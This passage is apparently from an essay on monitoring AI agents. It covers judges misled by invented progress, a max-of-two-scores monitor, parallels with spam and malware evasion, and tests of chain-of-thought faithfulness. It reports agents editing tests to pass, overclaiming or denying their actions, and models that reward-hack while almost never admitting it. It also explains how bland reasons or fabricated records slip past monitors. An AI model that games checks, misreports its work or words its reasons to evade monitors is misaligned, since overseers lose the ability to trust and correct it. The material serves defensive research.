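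Having the judge first list the task's requirements also helped some models, but less consistently. Extra computation helped proportionally more against confident wording than against invented progress. Using 32 votes from GPT-4o instead of 4 cut the relative increase in the false-positive rate from 23% to 15% under confident wording, and from 93% to 84% under invented progress.

When the judges were given strong warnings, or the reasons were removed altogether, the share of correct verdicts that the rewriting reversed fell by up to 30–40%, but the share of successful tasks that the judges recognised also fell by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly made the judges stricter without making them better at telling real from invented progress. Even with unaltered records, hiding the reasons lowered the share of successes that o4-mini recognised by about 13 points.

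Anthropic found the opposite with its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that approves or blocks the agent's commands after seeing only those commands and the user's messages. When Anthropic also showed the judge the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The two findings may differ because a click on a numbered page element means little without an explanation, while a command that deletes a branch is fairly clear on its own.

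### Tests of newer judges

The nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* are older models, and tests of 2026 judges give mixed results. Blunt persuasion now has little effect on the best ones. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to wrong answers, GPT-5.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reversed only 0.4–2.3% of their correct verdicts. The cheaper decision models varied far more, with five reversing under 5% and the other nine reversing 17–49%. Accuracy was a poor predictor of resistance here too, since the model with the worst result, Mercury-Decide, was one of the five most accurate.

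Ordinary self-reports also seem to do little harm when the judge can read the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges assessed code changes alongside either the agent's own final message or an unrelated message from the same agent. The agent's own message changed the rate at which a Gemini model, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol accepted failed patches by −1.2 to +0.7 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. It did not detectably help the judges either. However, these were agents' normal messages, written without any pressure to persuade a judge.

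A judge that can investigate for itself can still be misled by a false claim. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full record and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. On every dataset, a single false note from a supposed earlier screening reversed some of the verdicts that each judge had got right without it, even though the judges had the means to check the note. The note did not come from the agent, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much weight these judges would give to an agent's own excuses.

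*AgentVidBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for judges that look for specific evidence in records of agents answering questions about videos. Their scores depended on whether the evidence was there, not on how fluently the agent described its work. None of these tests involved rewriting an agent's reasons to persuade a 2026 judge, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would resist made-up claims of progress.

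### Letting reasons raise suspicion but not lower it

In all these experiments, the main danger is that a judge accepts an excuse for something that already looks suspicious from the record. Anthropic avoids this by hiding the agent's text from the judge, which can still be useful without it. In the first published tests, Anthropic's judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, while the testers caught 13.6%.

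A judge that isn't given the agent's reasons also misses any candid admissions in them, and it loses the advantage that Guan and colleagues found in reading the chain of thought. Anthropic describes its judge as a complement to monitors that read reasoning. The judge would not help with the date bug, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without running it.

A developer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by scoring each action twice. Let $s_0$ be the suspicion score from the task and the record alone, and $s_1$ the score once the judge also sees the stated reasons. The monitor uses the higher one:

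$$s=\max(s_0,\,s_1)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the monitor gives the test edit a score of 0.7 based on the record alone. A bland reason might bring $s_1$ down to 0.2, but the monitor still uses 0.7 and flags the edit. If the record alone scored only 0.3 but the agent openly admitted to cheating, $s_1$ might be 0.95, and the monitor would flag that edit too.

Using both scores keeps the catch rate from falling below that of the record-only score, even under optimization pressure. Suppose the record-only score catches 60% of bad edits, the score with reasons catches 90%, and each flags 3% of good edits. Together they catch at least 90% of bad edits and flag at most 6% of good ones. If the agent learns to write reasons so bland that the second score catches only 3%, the pair still catches at least 60%. A single judge that reads everything at once has no such minimum, because persuasive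 reasons can make it catch fewer bad edits than it would have from the record alone. Using two scores requires a second reading of every action and produces more false alarms.

Many of those false alarms would be honest corrections to tests that were wrong. To let them through, the monitor can credit a reason for any claim in it that the record or another trusted source confirms. For example, the agent might say that the test was wrong to expect the last day of February when a month is added to 31 January. If the specification requires 1 March, the claim is true, and the monitor can add that fact to the record before computing $s_0$. If the specification requires the last day of February, the claim is false and gets no credit. A statement of intention, such as wanting to make the test more robust, also gets no credit, because nothing in the record could confirm it.

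A program should establish the facts whenever possible, because this is hard for language-model judges. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best judge scored only 54.5% when evaluating research agents' tool use, and most judges had more trouble with unsupported claims than with structural errors. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) simplifies the judge's task. Software determined which files' contents had reached the agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared that list with the agent's final report. Claude marked a run as overclaiming if the agent claimed to have read files in full, at least one of those files was untouched, and the report included no qualification that accounted for the gap.

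A monitor has to check an agent's claims against its recorded actions, and also check those actions for any that the agent denies or omits. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) applied a simple rule to simulated banking conversations and found explicit claims of completion without a matching action in only 0.1% of them. Agents much more often denied something they had done. A monitor that checks only the agent's claims would miss these denials, as well as a summary that leaves out an edit to a test.

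A monitor's accuracy also depends on what its prompt asks it to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted errors in the records of a simulated support desk and gave them to a small, older model to judge. When the prompt told it to check every step, the model flagged all 200 errors that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and none of 100 clean records. When it saw the same steps but had to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean records fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. Even with the step-by-step prompt, the model was poor at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises added to replies, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts. A developer should therefore ask the monitor separately whether each action was acceptable and whether each statement was true.

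A monitor must check both that an agent's stated reason is true and that it would justify the particular action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its judge had identified the danger but accepted something the user really had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise overwriting the project's history. *AgentVidBench* notes that someone who already knows the answer can write a record afterwards that contains all the required evidence, and a judge reading only that record can't reliably tell it from a genuine one. The record therefore has to come from software that logs each action as it happens, outside the agent's control.

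## What happened to spam filters and malware detectors

Email providers and antivirus companies have long had to score material written to get past their detectors. Spammers reword their messages when a filter blocks them, and malware authors rewrite their programs when a scanner recognises them. In both fields, detectors worked, failed once spammers and malware authors adapted, and worked again after being updated. Developers who want to score an agent's reasons can learn from this history which kinds of evidence stayed useful under pressure.

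### Adding up the words in an email

The classic spam filter is naive Bayes, which Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, applied to email in 1998. It starts with the odds that any incoming message is spam. It then multiplies them by one ratio for each word $x_i$ in the message, which is how often that word appears in spam divided by how often it appears in legitimate mail:

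$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}\prod_i\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The method is naive because it treats words as independent within each class. In practice, "free" and "offer" tend to appear together, so the filter partly counts the same evidence twice and its probabilities are too extreme. Sahami and colleagues didn't take the probabilities literally, but found that a threshold of 99.9% worked reasonably well.

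Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, found the word "click" in 79.7% of a collection of spam and 1.2% of legitimate mail, a ratio of about 66. The other ratios are invented. The first three words belong to the sales pitch, and the spammer adds the last four to make the message look innocent.

| Word | Ratio | Odds of spam so far | Probability of spam |
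|---|---|---|---|
| click | 66 | 66 | 98.5% |
| free | 10 | 660 | 99.8% |
| offer | 3 | 1,980 | 99.95% |
| meeting | 1/5 | 396 | 99.7% |
| attached | 1/4 | 99 | 99.0% |
| thanks | 1/4 | 25 | 96% |
| draft | 1/5 | 5 | 83% |

The spammer can get past the filter without changing the pitch. With a threshold of 99.9%, the filter blocks the original message but passes it once the spammer adds "meeting". With the 90% threshold Graham used, the spammer has to add all four innocent words.

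Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the filter adds up a positive or negative weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold. The logistic regression classifier in the previous section has the same form. A classifier that scores an agent's reasons this way has the same weakness, because any phrase with a negative weight can offset an incriminating one.

Graham's filter used the 15 most telling words in each message. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, though these figures come from one person's inbox. One spam that got through was full of words common in Graham's correspondence, such as the names of programming languages. It passed by luck rather than by tuning, but optimization pressure would make such messages more common.

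If a filter counted only suspicious words, spammers couldn't lower a message's score by adding innocent ones, but the filter would block more legitimate mail because innocent words are real evidence that a message is legitimate. Graham gives the word probabilities for a legitimate message about programming that contained "color" (92% spam) and "California" (84%). Those two words alone would have put the message at 98% and blocked it. The filter let it through because it also contained innocent words like "continuation" and "example". Similarly, if an agent's stated reasons can't lower a monitor's suspicion score, the monitor will flag more harmless actions.

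### How many innocent words a spammer needs

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They tested two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other using logistic regression, which they call maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and set both to a false-positive rate of 10%.

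| What the spammer can learn from the filter | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 words | 149 words |
| Verdicts on about 3,100 or 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Verdicts on about 62,000 or 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Without any feedback, a spammer had to guess which words the filter had learned to associate with legitimate mail. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them as padding. Common English words worked, but a spammer usually needed over a thousand of them. The figures of 112 and 149 come from using words that were frequent in ordinary writing but rare in spam, drawn from whichever collection of ordinary writing worked best against the filter.

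When the spammer could use feedback instead of guessing, the logistic regression filter was easier to beat than naive Bayes, although it was more accurate and missed 31% less spam at the same false-positive rate. Its accuracy came partly from giving a few features very large weights. Its most innocent-looking feature alone supplied 63% of what a typical blocked spam needed to pass, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stricter penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60–100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

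A developer who compared monitors only on records from an agent that had not adapted to them would therefore have chosen the worse filter. Similarly, in the previous section's experiments, language-model judges with equal F1 scores differed greatly in how far invented progress misled them. When Lowd and Meek lowered the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% in a brief trial, the filters became more vulnerable. If a monitor has to be lenient with honest agents, a dishonest agent needs to change less to get past it.

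Two sensible-sounding defences did little. A filter could look for strings of unrelated words, but Lowd and Meek pointed out in 2005 that a sophisticated spammer could work the words into plausible text, perhaps by using a language model to generate sentences around them. Any current chatbot can do this, so looking for unrelated words is no longer a reliable way to detect padding. A filter could also give random verdicts some of the time to confuse anyone probing it, but the spammer could send more test messages and average out the noise.

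Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They added innocent words to spam until it passed, using the best list of 1,000 words they had found for each filter. The amount of spam blocked fell by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for logistic regression. After retraining on a separate batch of messages that included spam disguised with the same list, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

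This is an impressive recovery, but the simulated spammer did not respond to it. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The provider also needs correct labels for the disguised messages, which email users supply when they report spam. No comparable group of users reports an agent's bland reason for changing a test, unless another check has already exposed the edit.

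### A game with costs on both sides

A year earlier, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had modelled filtering as a game between a classifier and a sender. Each side gains or loses something with every message. The classifier loses a little if it passes spam and a lot if it blocks legitimate mail. The sender gains if a spam gets through but pays for every change to it. If $W(x,x')$ is the cost of changing message $x$ into $x'$, and $\Delta U$ is what the sender gains from getting it through, the sender looks for the cheapest $x'$ that passes and uses it only if

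$$W(x,x')<\Delta U$$

Otherwise the sender leaves the message alone. In their experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 units and adding a word cost 1, so the sender would add at most 19 or 20 words. They tested the game on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list.

Before the sender adapted, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spams. It missed all 481 after the sender added words with the least possible effort, and 408 when the sender could only replace words with synonyms. Having to keep roughly the same meaning protected the filter somewhat, but the sender could still disguise most spams with little enough effort.

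Dalvi and colleagues then built a classifier that took the sender's strategy into account. For each message, it finds the original spams that a sender would have turned into exactly that message and adds up their probabilities. A message that barely passes, and would fail without one of its innocent words, is suspicious because a sender who disguises spam only as much as necessary would stop there. When the sender added words, this classifier missed 93 spams, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed with no adversary. It also blocked no legitimate mail, while naive Bayes had blocked two legitimate messages. When the sender used synonyms, it missed 164 spams.

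The result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the sender believes the classifier is still ordinary naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns repeatedly, the game did not settle. The sender added innocent-looking words to spam, so the next filter counted those words as suspicious. The sender then dropped them, they looked innocent again, and the sender went back to using them. The classifier's results alternated between two levels for as long as the game ran. It still did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, so a provider would have good reason to keep updating its filter.

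The inequality is the most useful part of this model for a monitor of stated reasons. A spammer stops adapting when the disguise costs more than the sale is worth. For the agent with the date bug, replacing a candid reason with a bland one takes only a few different words, and the test passes either way. *W* is therefore close to zero, and almost any gain from passing the monitor is enough to justify the change. *W* may be higher for an agent that needs its chain of thought to solve the task.

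### Evidence that is expensive to replace

Graham was optimistic about spam because spammers had something to sell. A filter could force them to write blandly, but bland messages attract few buyers. The response rate was already at best 15 per million, so a weaker pitch could make spamming unprofitable. Graham predicted that the spam of the future would be a line of neutral text and a link. Such a message might get past the filter, but it would earn less, so the filter would reduce spam even if it didn't catch every message.

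Mail providers also relied on evidence outside the text. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on 251 messages that arrived after the ones it was trained on. With words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk but also blocked 6.6% of the legitimate mail. Adding about 35 telltale phrases barely helped, but with some 20 other features, such as the type of domain the sender used and the time of sending, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail. The test was small, and nobody was trying to beat the filter.

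Sender reputation systems use this kind of evidence systematically. A provider records which addresses and networks have sent spam and blocks or distrusts further mail from them. A spammer can easily rewrite a message, but a blocked sender needs a new place to send from. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues) reports that widely shared blacklists helped push spammers towards harder methods, including networks of hijacked computers and webmail accounts. Spam continued, and people who controlled hijacked computers began renting them to spammers.

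Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. In 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months and followed them to shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They then made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

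| What a defender takes away | What a replacement cost in 2010–2011 |
|---|---|
| Domain name | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Days or weeks of paperwork, set-up fees, and money the old bank may keep |

The number of suppliers alone would have been a misleading guide to weak points. One company had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but a spammer could move to another registrar quickly and cheaply. Banks were scarce because few would knowingly take such customers.

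Levchenko and colleagues only predicted that closing bank accounts would work. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, observed the effects after owners of well-known brands began reporting the shops' accounts to the card networks. They kept making test purchases and tracked what happened after each merchant account went out of use. The seller's next payment went through the same bank 36% of the time if no one had complained about the account, and 11% of the time if a brand owner had. Among software sellers, 38% of the next purchases failed altogether when the account had drawn a complaint, compared with 18% when it had not. Only 48 accounts in the study had drawn complaints, 16 of them for software, but the sellers' own messages confirm the trouble. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs of this kind had closed.

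The sellers adapted here too. Some pharmacies phoned customers or asked for identity documents to screen out investigators posing as buyers. Others stopped selling brand-name drugs so that brand owners had no grounds to complain. Many disguised their transactions as sales of groceries or cosmetics. Before the campaign, nearly 90% of pharmacy payments had the correct category code, but by the end up to 70% had a wrong one.

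But these adaptations were expensive. After one pharmacy began asking new customers for photo identification, a marketer who referred customers to it reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. A miscoded payment could also bring large penalties. Graham had hoped content filters would impose such costs. Closing bank accounts did so more reliably, because sellers could not get around it by rewriting anything.

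It is hard to say how much each of these measures helped keep email usable, and they also supported each other. Retraining makes a list of innocent words outdated, and reputation makes it harder to send the thousands of test messages needed to find a new list. Lowd and Meek noted that 100,000 test messages would be worth sending to get 10 million spams through, but even 10,000 might not be worth sending to get past a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham wanted each user to have a separately trained filter, so that a message tuned to pass one would fail many others.

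### From byte signatures to behaviour

Early virus scanners compared each program with a list of signatures, which are sequences of bytes found in known malware. A signature is precise and fast to check, but a malware author can change the bytes without changing what the program does. Some viruses encrypted most of their code differently in each copy. Perriot explains in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* that scanners usually handled these viruses by running the suspect program in a simulated computer until it had decrypted itself, then looking for the part that stayed the same. This took a lot of computing time, and it worked poorly against viruses that rewrote their whole code in each copy, leaving no constant part to find.

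The next detectors used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, to check whether any part matched a general template of harmful behaviour. Changing the bytes no longer helped attackers if the instructions still had the same effect. Moving from word lists to a language-model judge is roughly the same step, because the judge can recognise the same excuse in different words.

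In 2007, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda showed in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* that these detectors could fail too. They altered programs so that important values, such as the address of the next instruction, appeared only when the program ran. The altered programs still worked on Windows and Linux, and advanced detectors no longer recognised the malicious ones. In one version, finding such a value without running the program required solving a type of logic problem for which no fast general method is known. Moser and colleagues concluded that detectors also need dynamic analysis, which observes the instructions a program executes and so can reveal behaviour hidden from a reader of its code.

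Fred Cohen had proved years earlier that no virus detector can be perfect (Cohen 1984, *Cure of Computer Viruses*). Suppose a detector could correctly determine whether any program is a virus, meaning a program that copies itself into others. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". If the detector labels this program a virus, it doesn't spread, and if the detector labels it harmless, it does, so the detector is wrong either way.

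The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It doesn't establish how often a real detector will be wrong, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, stresses that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". A monitor of stated reasons can likewise survive while falling far short of perfection. Cohen also observed that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, though no detector can catch every virus. He expected the balance between viruses and detectors to shift over time, and recommended that defenders use a variety of detectors so that no single virus could defeat them all.

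Deciding what counts as harmful is still difficult when a detector watches behaviour. Cohen pointed out that a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, and that a compiler producing a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus. An AI agent's edit to a test is just as ambiguous. Cohen suggested flagging operations that are rare in normal use, but conceded that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it. Even then, the threshold helps the defender, because a virus that stays below it spreads more slowly.

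Many malware detectors are now classifiers trained on features of known good and bad programs. Published F1 scores for Android malware had reached 0.99 out of a possible 1, but researchers had often split old and new apps at random between training and test sets. The classifiers could therefore learn from malware that appeared after some of the apps they had to judge, which is impossible in real use. Some tests also contained a much larger share of malware than a real app store does. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2019) retested three of these classifiers on about 129,000 Android apps that spanned three years, using realistic proportions of malware and only training apps older than every test app. The classifiers did much worse, and their performance tended to decline as the test apps became newer.

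Some of that decline happens without anyone trying to evade the classifier, because ordinary apps change too. Agents also change, and Advani's classifiers did worse on newer models. A developer who shuffles all past records together before testing a monitor could therefore get a higher score than the monitor will reach on next month's agent.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) produced working malicious apps that evaded a well-known classifier and a version of it designed to resist such attacks, although the need to keep the apps working should have helped the defender. They added parts of harmless apps to the malicious ones, much as spammers add innocent words to spam. Their paper, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, sets four requirements for such an attack. The attacker must have a practical way to make the change, the app must keep its original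 function, it must look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the disguise must survive any simple clean-up before the scan.

Malware has to keep working, but this only stops attackers from removing the features it needs to function. If a classifier also counts harmless features in a program's favour, an attacker can add as many as necessary and leave the harmful part alone. Moser and colleagues' candidate, the instructions a program executes, is better because malware has to execute something harmful to do damage.

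### Where the comparison with agents holds

An agent's stated reasons are more like the text of a spam email than like malware, because the agent can reword them without breaking anything. If anything, the agent has more freedom than the spammer. A spam email has to persuade someone to buy, which limits how bland it can be, but a justification only has to satisfy its reader, so it can be as bland as a legitimate explanation.

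This also limits how much a developer can expect from retraining. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered after seeing examples of disguised spam because it still differed from legitimate mail. Graham thought that spammers could defeat such a filter for good only by making their messages indistinguishable from a user's ordinary mail, and that their need to sell would prevent this. Retraining a monitor will help if an agent has only found a new set of stock phrases, but it cannot help once the agent gives the same reasons for bad edits as for good ones.

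The history of payments suggests that a developer should rank evidence by how hard it would be for the agent to change, rather than by how well it works before the agent adapts. In the date-bug example, the agent can reword its reason with almost no effort. Replacing the edit to the test takes somewhat more effort, but the agent can do it, as a spammer replaces a domain name, by writing code that recognises the test instead. A correct result on dates the agent has never seen is the hardest to fake. If the monitor runs the finished program on a few dozen such dates, the agent can pass only by fixing the bug so that the program handles month ends properly.

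Many tasks have no quick check of the result, and those are the tasks where developers most want to read the agent's reasons. Checking outcomes also reveals little about side effects, such as an unauthorised change made elsewhere alongside a correct repair. The equivalent of the bank account will differ for each kind of misbehaviour. For an agent that copies private data out of a company's network, it might be the network connection, because the agent can give any reason for the transfer but must still send something over the connection.

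### Feedback, choice and time

Training can supply far more feedback than spammers had. To probe a filter, a spammer needed an email account behind the filter and had to send a message for each test. If the monitor's score is part of the reward, the model gets feedback on every attempt without any extra work. Suppose each training step covers 100 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so the monitor scores 1,600 attempts per step. The run would exceed the 3,083 test messages of Lowd and Meek's smaller attack on naive Bayes in its second step, and the 61,982 of their more thorough attack in its 39th. Real training runs can last much longer.

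An agent trained against a monitor can also get more detailed feedback than Lowd and Meek's attacker, who learned only whether the filter had blocked a message. If the monitor returns a number, it also shows how close each attempt came to passing, so training can reward small improvements. Adding noise to the score would probably help no more than it helped the spam filter, because training averages over many attempts.

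On the other hand, training uses feedback less systematically than the simulated spammer, which tested individual words in a planned order. A model's attempts vary in many ways at once, and most of that variation has nothing to do with the monitor. Training can reinforce a bland excuse only if the model sometimes produces one, and it may reinforce honest repairs instead. A spammer has no honest alternative, because sending no spam earns nothing. The number of scored attempts therefore indicates how much opportunity the model has to learn concealment, but it is a poor estimate of how fast the model will learn it.

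The developer can also keep the monitor's score out of the reward, so that the model receives no direct pressure to satisfy the monitor. A mail provider such as Gmail has no equivalent option, because it cannot prevent spammers from learning which of their messages arrive. Lowd and Meek's results give some idea of how much withholding feedback helps. To get past a logistic regression filter, an attacker without feedback needed 149 words, and one with plenty of feedback needed 9.

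Withholding the score does not eliminate the pressure. A spammer without feedback could still get through by imitating ordinary writing, and a model that has learned to write explanations people approve of might produce reasons that pass a monitor it has never encountered. Refusals during a session also give an agent some feedback. But these pressures are weaker and less specific than a reward for passing.

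A developer also has more time to respond than an email provider does. Spammers never stop adapting, so the provider has to respond whenever they change tactics. A model's weights stay fixed after training unless the developer trains it again, so the developer can study one version of the agent at length, including on tasks where the right answer is known, and repair the monitor before the agent changes again. McCoy and colleagues had to buy goods under false names to find out what online pharmacies were doing, and some pharmacies learned to recognise them and turned away buyers who looked like investigators. A developer can set up any number of test tasks, although an agent that recognised them could similarly behave well only while under test.

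A developer would lose these advantages by putting the monitor in the reward, retraining it on the new excuses when it stops working, and putting it back. As in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, each new monitor could catch the last round's wording and reward the model for finding wording it misses. A mail provider has to play this game, and can keep playing because customers continually report the spam that gets through and each missed message does little harm. A developer would have to find the missed edits some other way, and a single one could leave a wrong date calculation in a program that many people use.

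## Testing whether reasons track actions before any pressure is applied

Lowd and Meek could tell how much innocent words weakened their spam filters because they had already measured how much spam the filters caught without them. A developer needs the same kind of baseline for an agent's stated reasons. If the reasons for bad edits already look like the reasons for good ones, the monitor can't tell the edits apart, and optimization pressure can't make it any worse. Its true-positive rate might be 3% both before and after training, and a developer who measured it only afterwards would blame the training for a problem that already existed.

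### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

Checking that a sample of reasons makes sense does not provide this baseline. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind a model's decision. If an agent changes the date test and writes that the expected value was out of date, the reason is plausible. It is faithful only if that is why the agent changed the test, which a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

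Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because anyone who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. A language-model judge that rates how sound a reason seems has the same problem, since it also measures only plausibility.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers trivia questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights misrepresent how the system works, but a user can learn from them which answers to trust. An agent's stated reasons can be useful to a monitor in the same way, even if they are unfaithful.

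They also recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, rather than asking whether they are faithful, yes or no. Every explanation simplifies what happened inside the model, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. A developer choosing a monitor also needs to know the degree of faithfulness for their own model and task.

### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

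Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether stated reasoning is faithful, so they change something and watch what happens to the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added a feature to the prompt that should have been irrelevant, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. According to the essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar cases that differed in such a feature, which affected the final answer but did not appear in any chain of thought. The written reasoning therefore could not have been the whole cause of the answer.

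In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning instead. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice collections, then cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer without the rest of its reasoning, the rest probably made no difference. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

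In a second experiment, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning, and the original model continued from there. One question was what share of people own at least four televisions if 30% own one and 24% of those own four or more. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model used the wrong figure in its calculation and chose a different answer. The table gives results for four of the eight collections. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened, with 0 meaning never.

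| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 57 academic subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the logic problems, writing out its reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only one point, yet the reasoning affected its answers more than in any other collection except algebra. So a developer can't judge how much an agent relies on its reasoning by how much the reasoning improves its results. On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, perhaps because the largest model already knew more of the answers.

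These numbers come from 2023 models that reasoned aloud only when prompted, so they are mainly of historical interest, but a developer can still use the method. If an agent has to write a reason before each edit, the developer can substitute a different reason and see whether the edit changes. If the agent alters the test whichever reason is there, it is not acting on what it wrote. Lanham and colleagues note that even a reason that steers the edit can be incomplete. When the agent writes its justification after the edit, the developer has to go back to changing the prompt.

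### The cue test

Later researchers turned Turpin and colleagues' idea into a standard procedure.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a planted hint that favours a different option, for instance a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the question only if the model's answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasons in the cases that remain and count how many mention the hint.

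The result is a mention rate:

$$\text{mention rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasons mention the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

Suppose a developer asks 500 questions, the hint changes 100 of the answers, and the model's stated reasons mention the hint in 25 of those 100 cases. The mention rate is then 25%. The other 400 questions don't count, because a model that ignored the hint had nothing to disclose. With only 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

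Some of the 100 answers might have switched without the hint, since models often answer differently on a second attempt. To estimate how many, the developer can ask all 500 questions again without the hint. If 10 answers move to the option that the hint would have favoured, then about 10 of the 100 switches would probably have happened anyway. If none of those 10 answers mentioned the hint, the corrected rate is 25 out of 90, or 28%. The problem is smaller when hints point to wrong answers, because a model that reconsiders a question is more likely to move towards the right answer.

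Selecting the cases where the hint worked also introduces a subtler error, because it favours cases where a model that varies between two answers gave the hinted one by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests to a new language model, addresses this by using some responses to choose the prompts where the intervention has an effect and different responses to score the monitor. The testers sample 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without it.

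### Anthropic's results

Anthropic ran the cue test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some hints were harmless, such as a professor's opinion. Others were more worrying because they gave the model an answer it had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19%.

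Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that included it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which is discouraging for monitoring because developers are least able to check an agent's work themselves when the task is hard.

Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models omitted the hints because they hardly needed their chains of thought for these questions. They therefore trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and coding problems, rewarding it only for its results and not for its reasoning. The mention rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, despite much more training.

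In the last experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to use this reward hack on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the test settings, it mentioned the hack less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. For example, given a question about cancer risk and a hint favouring "fish", a model might argue at length that fish is the correct choice.

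The 2% comes from a model whose training had rewarded the hack, so it is not a baseline. It still shows that a model can hack nearly every task and almost never admit it, even when no monitor is scoring its reasons. Anthropic cautioned that the tests were contrived and used multiple-choice questions, none of which was hard enough to require a chain of thought.

### Mention rates in 2026

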